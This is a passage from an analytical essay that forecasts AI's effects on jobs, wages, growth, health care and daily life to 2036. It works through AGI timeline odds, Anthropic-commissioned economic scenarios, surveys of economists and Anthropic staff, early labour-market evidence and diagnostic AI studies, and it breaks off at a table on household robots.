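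Narayanan doubts that any particular skill at which radiologists outperform AI explains the profession's growth, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If he is right, even a complete list of the tasks AI can do would not be enough to predict which jobs will disappear.

People who hold short timelines can reply that Hinton was talking about narrow systems that read images, while AGI, by Alexander's definition, could do the whole job, including the telephone call to the surgeon. This reply is fair regarding the second assumption, but it doesn't address legal responsibility or how many scans people will want once they are cheap. The radiologist case is therefore strong evidence against predicting job losses from test scores, but weaker evidence about what hospitals would do with AGI.

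### AI that does the integration work

Alexander thinks that comparisons with the personal computer overlook AGI's ability to do the work of adoption itself. Computers were hard to adopt because a firm needed specialist software, an IT department and security experts, and often didn't want to hire all those people. With AGI, a company could sign a contract today, and the AI could start fitting itself into the company's systems and planning how to train the staff tomorrow. In most of the futures he imagines, AI smarter than the top human geniuses arrives to help while the first AGI is still spreading.

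This argument applies to some steps more than others. Suppose a ten-year delay consists of five years spent connecting software, rewriting procedures and training people, and five spent waiting for regulators, insurers and boards of directors. If AI does the first kind of work ten times faster, the delay falls to five and a half years. Even if AI does that work instantly, the delay is still five years. In the case of driverless taxis, better driving software would have prevented the November ban, but Waymo would still have needed its permits.

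Alexander agrees that regulation is the strongest reason to expect a long gap. But he argues that it delayed even Waymo by only about five years, that some jobs need no government approval, and that success in those jobs will persuade regulators elsewhere. He does not mention that a new firm built around AI can avoid reorganisation, since it has no old departments to rearrange, and can take customers from firms that do. This would work better in bookkeeping than in running a hospital, because most people can change their accountant more easily than their hospital.

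One sign that AI has begun to do its own integration would be that AI companies need fewer people to do that work. In 2025 OpenAI employed "forward deployed engineers" to work at customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. If the number of such staff per customer falls steeply while customers' use of AI grows, what Alexander argued is starting to happen, but if AI companies keep hiring them in proportion to sales, the comparison with the computer still holds.

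### From arrival date to half of knowledge jobs

Alexander estimates a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034, and 75% by 2045. Alexander also estimates a 25% chance that the "diffusion gap" between AGI and AI doing half of knowledge jobs will be under 3 years, and a 50% chance that it will be under 10. These odds are enough to roughly estimate the chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs by the end of 2036.

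For each year in which AGI might arrive, multiply the chance that it arrives then by the chance that the gap fits into the time left, and add up the results:

P(half of knowledge jobs by end of 2036) = Σ P(AGI arrives in year y) × P(gap is shorter than the time left after y)

Alexander gives probabilities for only some years, so the calculation interpolates linearly between them. AGI had not arrived by December 2026, so the first 25% falls in 2027. The next 25% is spread evenly over the seven years from 2028 to 2034, at about 3.6 percentage points a year. After that the rate is about 2.3 points a year, which adds 4.5 points by the end of 2036. The probability that the gap has ended rises from zero to 25% over the first three years, then by about 3.6 points a year, reaching 50% at ten years. The calculation also assumes that the gap's length does not depend on when AGI arrives.

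| AGI arrives in | Chance | Years left | Average chance that the gap fits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 9 to 10 | 48.2% | 12.1% |
| 2028–2034 | 25% | 2 to 9 | 33.6% | 8.4% |
| 2035–2036 | 4.5% | 0 to 2 | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| **By the end of 2036** | **54.5%** | | | **about 21%** |

Alexander's estimates imply that AGI is slightly more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2036, but that there is only about a 21% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge jobs by then. More than half of that chance comes from the possibility that AGI arrives in 2027. If 2027 ends without AGI and his other estimates stay the same, the chance falls to 12%.

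If AI does enough of its own integration to halve the gap, the gap is 25% likely to be shorter than a year and a half and 50% likely to be shorter than five years. Halving also brings some gaps that were originally between 10 and 20 years inside the deadline. Alexander gives no figures for gaps that long, so the new answer depends on what we assume about them. If no gaps fall in that range, the answer rises to 25%. If the straight line continues past ten years, it rises to 35%.

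Early arrival might also go with fast diffusion. In the most extreme version, the earliest arrivals always have the shortest gaps. Pairing the 25% point for arrival, the end of 2027, with a three-year gap gives a 25% chance that AI is doing half of knowledge jobs by the end of 2030. Pairing the 50% point, the end of 2034, with a ten-year gap gives a 50% chance by the end of 2044. The end of 2036 is 6 years into that 14-year interval, so linear interpolation gives a probability of 25% + 25% × 6/14, or about 36%.

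| Assumption | Chance that AI does half of knowledge jobs by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Gap does not depend on arrival date | 21% |
| Gap halved | 25–35% |
| Earliest arrivals have the shortest gaps | 36% |
| Gap halved, and earliest arrivals have the shortest gaps | 43% |
| Earliest arrivals have the longest gaps | 0% |

The last row is also an extreme, but the idea behind it is reasonable. AGI in 2027 would arrive before anyone had adapted laws, contracts and office habits to it, and would soon run into the shortage of computing power that Alexander expects around 2028. But if AGI comes early, it will probably be because AI sped up its own development, and the same process would soon produce systems much better at getting themselves adopted. The second consideration seems somewhat stronger, so a figure between 20% and 35% is a fair reading of Alexander's estimates.

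The 21% estimate could be too low because it gives AI no chance of doing half of knowledge jobs before it is able to do 90% of them. A system able to do 60% might do half if employers moved quickly. But Alexander's figures also assume no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause in AI research. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop AI, so by his own estimates the true probability could be well below 21%.

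Alexander's estimates imply a 39% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2031. The same method can estimate what follows, assuming the delay between AGI and its effect on jobs doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives by the end of 2031, there is a 45% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge jobs by the end of 2036. If it doesn't, the chance is 5%. So even if AGI arrives by 2031, it is more likely than not that people will still be doing most of those jobs at the end of 2036.

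## Predicting jobs, wages and economic growth

If AI takes over a third of an accountancy firm's work, the firm might dismiss a third of its accountants, pay them all less, or take on more clients. Which it does depends on more than what AI can do, so a forecast about jobs must also account for how employers, investors and displaced workers respond. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model these responses in the American economy up to 2030. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic sells the technology whose effects they estimate, and their figure for how many tasks AI already affects comes from people's use of Claude. But they have published the equations, so other economists can rerun the model with different numbers.

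### How the model works

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can try their own assumptions, models every job as a bundle of tasks and gives nursing as an example. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help a nurse draft discharge instructions (which economists call augmentation) or order the ward's supplies without her (automation). It may also give her new tasks, such as checking how well an AI has sorted incoming patients by urgency.

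Hospitals won't all hand over their supply orders on the same day, so the economists count single performances of a task, such as one order or one contract review. They describe AI's progress with five numbers and choose three sets of values for the start of 2030:

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
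| Use: how often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain: extra productivity when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation: share of that use in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying reach by use gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30%. In the model, AI affects only knowledge work (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employs 62.4% of American workers. The three shares therefore equal about 6%, 19% and 48% of knowledge work.

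The effect on productivity follows from a short formula:

productivity gain ≈ labour share × reach × use × logarithm of the gain

The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, starts at 60%. A gain of 57% has a natural logarithm of 0.45, so the substantial scenario gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by much more, 8.3%, because automated work needs computers and data centres, and investors build more of them. The country ends up with 13.8% more capital than it would have had without AI, which adds roughly five points to GDP because capital earns about 40% of income.

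When a firm automates a task, all the pay for that task goes to whoever owns the machine, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. To a first approximation:

proportional fall in labour share ≈ A × (1 − N) − ½ × A × G + ⅓ × R

A is the share of all work that AI does alone, N is the number of new human tasks per automated task, G is the logarithm of the gain, and R is the rise in the cost of renting capital. The term with G reduces the fall in the labour share because tasks depend on one another. A cheap contract review has little use without the negotiation that follows, so more spending goes to work that people still do. The term with R increases the fall because owners of scarce capital can charge more. In the substantial scenario, A is 75% of 12%, or 9%, and R is about 4.5%. The fall is 0.09 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.45 + 0.33 × 0.045, or about 6%, which takes the labour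 share from 60% to about 56%.

To estimate unemployment, Korinek and colleagues simulate the labour market month by month. As AI takes over tasks, firms want fewer knowledge workers at the going wage. Firms would keep everyone if wages fell far enough at once, but the economists assume that only half of the gap closes each year, so firms lay people off in the meantime. Employers elsewhere are hiring, since demand for houses and electricians rises as the economy grows richer, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. The economists calculate from past data that looking for work outside one's own occupational group is only 17% as effective as looking within it. They keep that figure in the modest scenario and cut it to 8% and 4% in the others, because they assume that switching is harder when many people try it at the same time.

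Dividing all workers into two groups is crude. The paper counts registered nurses as knowledge workers, but the web page names nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into, so neither group's results are a sound basis for predicting what nurses will earn.

### Three versions of 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work done with AI | 0% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
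| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Knowledge workers' wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
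| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI gives the economy about ten extra months of ordinary growth, spread over several years, and few people would notice. The changes in the substantial scenario are much larger. Growth would be 5.4%, higher than in the best year of the dot-com boom (4.7% in 1999), and the labour share would fall almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. But overall unemployment would be an ordinary 4.6%, so someone who watched only that number could conclude that AI had little effect.

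The extreme scenario changes which jobs pay well. Suppose that without AI an accountant would earn $80,000 in 2030 and an electrician $60,000 (both invented figures). In this scenario, the accountant would earn about $71,000 and the electrician about $80,000. The accountant's salary assumes they still have a job, and nearly one in five knowledge workers would not. Overall unemployment would be 11.9%, higher than the worst annual averages after the 2008 financial crisis (just under 10%) and during the Covid-19 pandemic (about 8%).

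All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for about 10% of those, or 1.4% of all work. Almost all of the divergence in output and jobs comes after 2027, but AI use diverges earlier. On the S-shaped curves that Korinek and colleagues assume, AI would be involved in about 2.2% of all work at the end of 2027 in the modest scenario, 3.9% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. A good survey of working hours could distinguish the modest scenario from the extreme one while their unemployment rates were still close.

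The economists don't say how likely any of the scenarios is, and McCrory, one of the five, calls them "not predetermined" in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Without probabilities, the scenarios are hard to score, because no outcome between the modest and the extreme would count against them. Scott Alexander's odds for AGI and for the diffusion gap imply about a 6% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge jobs by the start of 2030, if the gap's length doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If the earliest arrivals have the shortest gaps, the chance is about 19%. The extreme scenario requires AI to be involved in about half of knowledge *work*, which is easier than doing half of the jobs, because a firm can use AI for half of everyone's tasks before it can replace anyone. Alexander's views therefore imply a somewhat higher probability for that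 scenario, but he gives no figure from which to calculate it.

### Why workers as a whole gain almost nothing

In the extreme scenario the economy is a third larger than it would have been, and the average wage is higher, but the total paid to workers barely changes. Take an economy that would have produced $100 without AI. Workers would have received 60% of it, or $60, and owners of capital $40. With AI the economy produces $132, but the labour share is down to 45%:

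0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60

Workers still receive about $60. Owners of capital receive about $72, 81% more than before, so they get nearly all of the gain. Average pay can rise even though total pay stays flat, because fewer people are employed.

A large part of the workers' $60 shifts from knowledge workers to other workers. Without AI, knowledge workers would have earned about $37 of the $60, and they lose 31% of that, nearly $12. Other workers gain nearly the same amount, which raises their combined pay by about half, partly through higher wages and partly through extra jobs. Out of every 100 people in the labour force, about 13 fewer have knowledge jobs than in 2026. Other occupations have absorbed only about five of these 13, and the remaining eight are unemployed.

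The winners could afford to compensate the losers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore knowledge workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They also note that people hurt by earlier shocks, such as those in American manufacturing regions damaged by Chinese imports, mostly weren't compensated. Predicting how an office worker's household will live in 2032 therefore also requires predicting tax and welfare policy.

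Many of the capital owners are also workers with pensions and savings. The model doesn't track individuals, so it cannot show how many households would make up for their lost wages with gains on their shares.

### The assumptions that matter most

Wages depend heavily on how quickly investors can build more capital. The economists assume that a 1% rise in the return on capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply increases by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2% lower than without AI. If capital is available without limit at the old price, the average wage is 30.1% higher. Nobody has measured how much supply responds to returns for data centres, and this response determines whether average pay rises or falls. A shortage of chips or electricity would hold down wages by making capital expensive, but it would also save some jobs by slowing automation.

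Another assumption decides whether knowledge workers suffer through lower pay or lost jobs. These are results for the extreme scenario:

| How fast wages adjust | Knowledge workers' wage, compared with no AI | Knowledge workers' unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half of the gap closes each year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth of the gap closes each year | +2.8% | 24.0% |

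The same AI, used equally widely, could cause very little unemployment in the United States or a great deal, depending on how wages are set. A forecaster who predicts mass unemployment and sees office pay collapse instead has misjudged wage-setting, even though the forecast was right about AI. Predictions about disruption should therefore cover both wages and jobs, for instance by forecasting the total pay of knowledge workers, which falls if either does.

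AI that takes over many tasks but does them only a little more cheaply is worse for workers than very good AI, because it moves their pay to the owners of machines without making the country much richer. Suppose AI advances as in the substantial scenario but works alone 90% of the time, creates no new tasks, and runs on capital that is slow to expand. Suppose also that displaced workers change occupation as slowly as in the extreme scenario. GDP then rises by 7.2%, and compensating knowledge workers would use up 84% of that gain.

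Several omissions probably make the results too mild. Fortune (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. Unemployed people spend less, so other people lose their jobs too, and no version of the model includes this. It also leaves out robots. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of new ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because physical experiments still slow research down and ideas take time to accumulate, whereas many people with short timelines expect AI to speed up research enormously. The model can produce runaway growth from AI improving itself only through the values the user chooses for reach and gain. According to Anthropic, more than one of the economists who reviewed the model thought it underestimated AI's effect on technological progress.

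Other reviewers thought the opposite mistake was likely. Some questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. Korinek himself stresses in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that everything depends on adoption, because amazing AI that nobody uses will have no economic effect.

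### What economists expect

The main independent evidence comes from a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026. It covered academic economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was for GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly faster than in official projections.

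The survey also asked for forecasts conditional on "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On average, economists gave this a 14% chance of being the scenario closest to reality. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists what they thought would follow:

| Economists' forecasts if progress is rapid | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
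| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

These economists imagined AI at least as capable as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, and better at physical work, yet they expected growth of 3.3% rather than the scenario's 15.4%. Their figure falls between the modest and substantial scenarios. So the two groups disagree about how AI would affect the economy, and not only about AI itself. The economists may have expected slow adoption, or bottlenecks that the model leaves out. They may also have had trouble imagining growth far above recent American rates. They were surveyed before much of 2026's progress, so their 14% may be out of date, but that progress is no reason to revise their growth forecast, which already assumes such capable AI.

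Their unemployment forecast captures only part of the fall in employment, because the unemployment rate doesn't count people who are neither working nor looking for work. If 59% of adults are in the labour force and 6% of those are unemployed, 55.5% of adults have jobs, compared with 60.1% in 2025. If the share of adults in the labour force had stayed at its 2025 level, the rise in unemployment would have lowered the figure only to 58.8%. Nearly three-quarters of the fall therefore comes from lower participation in the labour force. Some of the people outside it are pensioners in an ageing population, but the researchers attribute about half of the decline in participation by 2050 to AI, equivalent to some ten million jobs. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better measure to forecast, since ageing affects it less and it still reflects people who give up looking for work.

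Economists' forecasts also varied widely. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that, assuming rapid AI progress, their forecasts for labor force participation in 2030 ranged from 54.7% at the 10th percentile to 62.3% at the 90th. The higher figure is close to today's rate. Most economists still expected employment of general clerks and customer service clerks to fall by 2030.

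### What the public and Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the public and 91% of staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI could handle at least 80% of the work in their own jobs by then. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), workers on average expect AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expect 75%.

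The economists used their model to calculate the GDP growth in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees, which is higher than even the extreme scenario. Different views of how much time AI would save contributed most to the gap. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of employees said a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of the public.

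Anthropic's employees know more than most people about coming advances in AI. But many of them write software, which is what AI does best, and they have the newest models and colleagues who know how to use them. Even if they were completely right about AI, they would probably overestimate how much time it saves someone such as a probation officer. Some also own shares in the company, and they joined it knowing it was founded on the belief that AI will be transformative.

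The growth figures come from the model, and nobody was asked to forecast them. Staff of AI companies in the March survey did forecast GDP directly, and their median was 2.5%, the same as everyone else's. They were different people at different companies, asked some months earlier, but that can hardly explain a gap between 2.5% and 17.1%. It seems more likely that people with strong views about AI's abilities don't consider what those views imply for the economy, or that they do but expect something to limit the effect. A forecaster who answers questions about both AI's abilities and GDP can find out which explanation applies to them.

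Sacher and colleagues found that, among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The relationship was very similar in the two groups. Staff and public seem to share a rough theory of how the labour market works but disagree about how good AI will be.

### Amodei's warning

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, meaning by some point between May 2026 and May 2030. He urged companies and policymakers to stop "sugarcoating" the risk (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*).

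Amodei's warning gives a number and a date, which most such statements don't. But "could" gives no probability, and he didn't say which jobs count as entry-level or whose statistics should be used to check the prediction. For comparison, in the extreme scenario unemployment reaches 11.9%, near the bottom of his range, four months before his final deadline, and knowledge jobs fall by 21.5% overall. If all of those losses fell on junior staff, and junior staff held about 40% of knowledge jobs, half of the entry-level jobs would go. If junior and senior staff lost jobs at the same rate, only 21.5% of entry-level jobs would go, and his prediction would fail even in the extreme scenario.

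Amodei's account has changed since 2025. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", so that workers become ten times as productive. In June he said that significant, lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Someone scoring his predictions should use the 2025 statement, because only it had a deadline, and treat the later remarks as revisions.

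### The record to late 2026

Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, a month after Amodei's window opened. There were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age with a job was close to its highest in decades. In July, McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had had no significant effect on the American labour market. He compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs, and found that unemployment had not risen in the first group relative to the second. Guy Berger reached much the same conclusion about the average effect in October.

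McCrory also said, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", but added, "at least not because of AI". That qualification will make his forecast harder to score if a recession starts before July 2027. A fall in AI investment could cause a recession, and people would then disagree about whether AI was to blame.

His comparison of changes over time is more informative than a comparison of levels. Ingram cites an analysis showing that unemployment is lower in the jobs most exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. We would expect that even without AI, because office workers have long had lower unemployment than manual workers. For normal times, Korinek and colleagues use unemployment rates of 2.9% for knowledge workers and 5.4% for everyone else.

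Output per hour grew 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, up from 1.6% before the pandemic, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of McCrory's essay. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI. But the period began before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot explain all of it, and the 0.4-point difference is small enough that changes in hiring and hours after the pandemic could account for it.

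The clearest signs of trouble are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used monthly records of millions of Americans from the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared employment in the most and least exposed ones within the same firms, so that a bad year for one company would affect both groups. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by about 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

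McCrory accepts that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has softened, but he finds it hard to separate AI's effect from those of the slowdown after the pandemic, higher interest rates and remote work. Comparing jobs within a firm doesn't fully solve this problem, because a firm that can't borrow cheaply might cut junior programmers first whether or not it uses AI. AI would explain reasonably well why the decline has affected juniors but not seniors, since chatbots are good at textbook knowledge and poor at knowing how a particular company works. The same pattern could also appear at a company that hired too many graduates in 2021 and preferred not to dismiss anyone.

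The Stanford findings are compatible with McCrory's. American statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never had a job aren't counted in any occupation. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, unemployment in exposed occupations may not rise. The unemployment rate in those occupations is therefore a poor test of Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs. Payroll counts of people aged 22 to 25 in the same occupations would be a better test, though the 13% relative fall in the Stanford findings is still far below the half he warned about.

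Worries about jobs are also greater among the young. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found more concern about displacement among Claude users early in their careers and among those whose work AI had sped up most. People who have seen AI do their work in a tenth of the time have some reason to worry, but whether they lose their jobs also depends on how much more of that work customers will want, which they can't predict any better than an economist can.

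### The case against lasting mass unemployment

A report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, sorts experts into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades or longer, and the "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities than it destroys. The patient and the excited can expect substantial automation and still doubt that it will leave large numbers of people permanently out of work.

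Alarmed writers often compare workers with horses, which farmers stopped using once tractors could do the same work. Albrecht (2026) disputes this analogy in *You are not a horse*. A related post from the International Center for Law & Economics objects that the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that "AI will eventually be a perfect substitute". Once someone assumes that AI can replace people at everything, the conclusion follows. It is harder to establish how easily AI can replace them now, in which tasks and industries, and what would have to happen for that to change. McCrory points out that no occupation on the American government's list has all its tasks covered by current uses of Claude.

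Demand might also grow enough to keep people employed. If AI does 90% of an accountant's job, each accountant can serve ten times as many clients, so accountancy employs as many people as before only if clients buy ten times as much. Demand for software might grow that much, because companies always seem to want more of it, but few people need more tax returns. Korinek and colleagues assume throughout that when a task becomes 10% cheaper, people buy only about 5% more of it, so employment in that task falls. In an occupation where people would buy 15% more, the same AI would create jobs. The reviewers who doubted that exposed occupations would shrink were in effect questioning this assumption, and the growth in radiologists' employment shows that they could be right about at least some professions.

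Even in the extreme scenario, the unemployed are between jobs rather than permanently out of work. There are so many of them because AI displaces workers faster than other employers hire them. Given enough time, investors would build more capital, wages would adjust, people would retrain, and in standard economic models the average wage would end up higher than without AI. But Lichtenberg points out that this adjustment takes time, and Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than any earlier general technology. If AI keeps taking over new tasks, displaced workers may have to retrain for jobs that are themselves about to disappear.

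For the years up to 2036, slower hiring of beginners and weaker pay in office jobs seem more likely than lasting mass unemployment. The hiring slowdown may already have begun, and neither change requires AI to do whole jobs. Mass unemployment would be more likely if AGI arrived early and firms adopted it within a few years. It would be more likely still if robots also improved, because in the model by Korinek and his co-authors, displaced office workers find new jobs almost entirely in occupations that AI doesn't affect. The model excludes rapid progress in robotics, which they give as their main reason for stopping at 2030.

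## Predicting everyday life at home, in health care and in leisure

Outside paid work, AI could change how people get medical advice, do housework, find company and choose music. Some of these changes have started without AGI. To judge whether a prediction, if it came true, would be evidence that AGI is arriving soon, a forecaster can ask whether it would still come true if AI stopped improving in December 2026 and companies kept selling their existing products. The number of people asking chatbots about their symptoms would still rise, so that rise is weak evidence of AGI. A steep fall in the number of people seeing a doctor would be stronger evidence, because most people would still see one if AI stopped improving.

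If AGI arrives late in 2031, daily life that year will mostly reflect earlier, weaker AI. Daily life should therefore differ much more between the early-AGI and slow-change scenarios in 2036 than in 2031.

### An early scenario with its dates halved

In *The next decades might be wild* (2022), AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined daily life in a world where AI would probably become transformative by around 2036. In his scenario for the 2020s, software assistants become as normal as Google, most children have some virtual friends, and AI can turn a written description into a realistic 30-minute video, but robots still struggle outside the laboratory. Robots start replacing plumbers and mechanics in the 2030s. In the 2040s they mow lawns and fix roofs, and people talk to artificial friends for hours every day.

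In April 2023 Hobbhahn wrote that these dates were too late, and he later said he expected almost everything to happen in half the time or less. Halving the time from the end of 2022 moves the end of 2030 to the end of 2026, 2040 to 2031, and 2050 to 2036. The roof-fixing robots and the hours with artificial friends would then come between 2031 and 2036, and everything he had expected this decade should have happened by now.

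Robots still struggle, as Hobbhahn expected. Assistants have spread more slowly than the halved dates imply. In February 2026, 42% of American adults said they ever used a chatbot to search for information (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026), far fewer than used Google in 2022. For assistants, his original date of 2030 looks more reasonable than the revised one. Hobbhahn also expected AI to take over the digital world before the physical one, by no more than five to ten years. If he is right and AGI arrives in 2031, homes could still lack capable robots in 2036.

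### Medical advice and treatment

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. Most medical AI takes in all the symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO first selects questions about the patient's history and identifies what matters in the physical examination, then orders tests and uses the results to determine whether more are needed. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts who work on the case together.

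The researchers tried it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Doctors with textbooks and online references | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

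On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. This smaller gap matters more for ordinary patients, since few of them have an illness unusual enough to appear in a medical journal. All the cases were simulations, and each doctor was a generalist working alone, whereas a hospital would bring in specialists for the hardest cases. The study didn't measure whether patients got better, although Microsoft titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The company plans to test the system on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but hasn't given a start date.

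Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported in April that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Current AI can therefore diagnose many patients well from a written record, and wider use of it for diagnosis would not require AGI.

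Some patients already use AI chatbots for their health without waiting for hospitals to provide them. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The share was 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those aged 65 and over. Of all adults surveyed, 25% use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In Pew's February survey, only 20% said they used chatbots "to get medical advice". The difference between 20% and 34% probably comes mostly from the wording, since people asked about eight specific uses are likely to remember more of them.

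So far, people mostly use chatbots alongside doctors. In a February poll by the health research organisation KFF, about eight in ten American adults said they had gone to a doctor or other professional for health information in the past year, and about three in ten said they had used AI (The Star, *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice*, 2026). In a larger survey from late 2025, more than half of those using AI for health did so before or after seeing a doctor. But among recent users, 27% said they did not want to pay for a visit and 14% said they couldn't afford one (HealthDay, 2026). These people might switch to AI entirely if it could prescribe.

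AGI would matter most for parts of a doctor's job such as following a patient for years, noticing that a treatment has stopped working and deciding when to refer someone to a specialist. If AGI arrives by 2031, many people will probably get routine diagnoses and repeat prescriptions without a human clinician by 2036. On a slow-change view like Narayanan and Kapoor's, doctors would use AI heavily by then but would still sign the prescriptions. The law could keep doctors in that role even with AGI, because legislators decide who may prescribe and courts decide who pays for mistakes.

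The best measure would be the share of prescriptions that no human approved. Until someone collects that data, the share of people who consult a health professional each year, eight in ten, is a usable baseline. The number of visits is harder to interpret because chatbots can also add visits, for example by persuading a nervous patient to have a lump examined.

New treatments will take longer than new advice, since a drug that AI designs in a week still has to go through human trials. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made in June and July 2026, assuming either slow or rapid progress in AI by 2030. The rapid scenario requires at least as much of AI as most definitions of AGI do. As Wladawsky-Berger quotes it, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of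 research in days or weeks.

Experts' forecasts of life expectancy and of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will reveal little about AGI by 2036. The median expert expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. If that ten-year gap opened at a steady rate from 2023, it would be about 1.7 years by 2036, smaller than the drop in life expectancy during the Covid-19 pandemic. The experts also expected the three diseases, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, to kill 500,000 in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. Many of them doubted that AI-discovered treatments would matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high.

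### Chores, errands and home robots

Videos of robots doing housework rarely show how often the robots fail. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged robots task by task for Epoch AI on reliability, speed and whether they could handle unfamiliar homes and objects.

| Task | Best evidence by February 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
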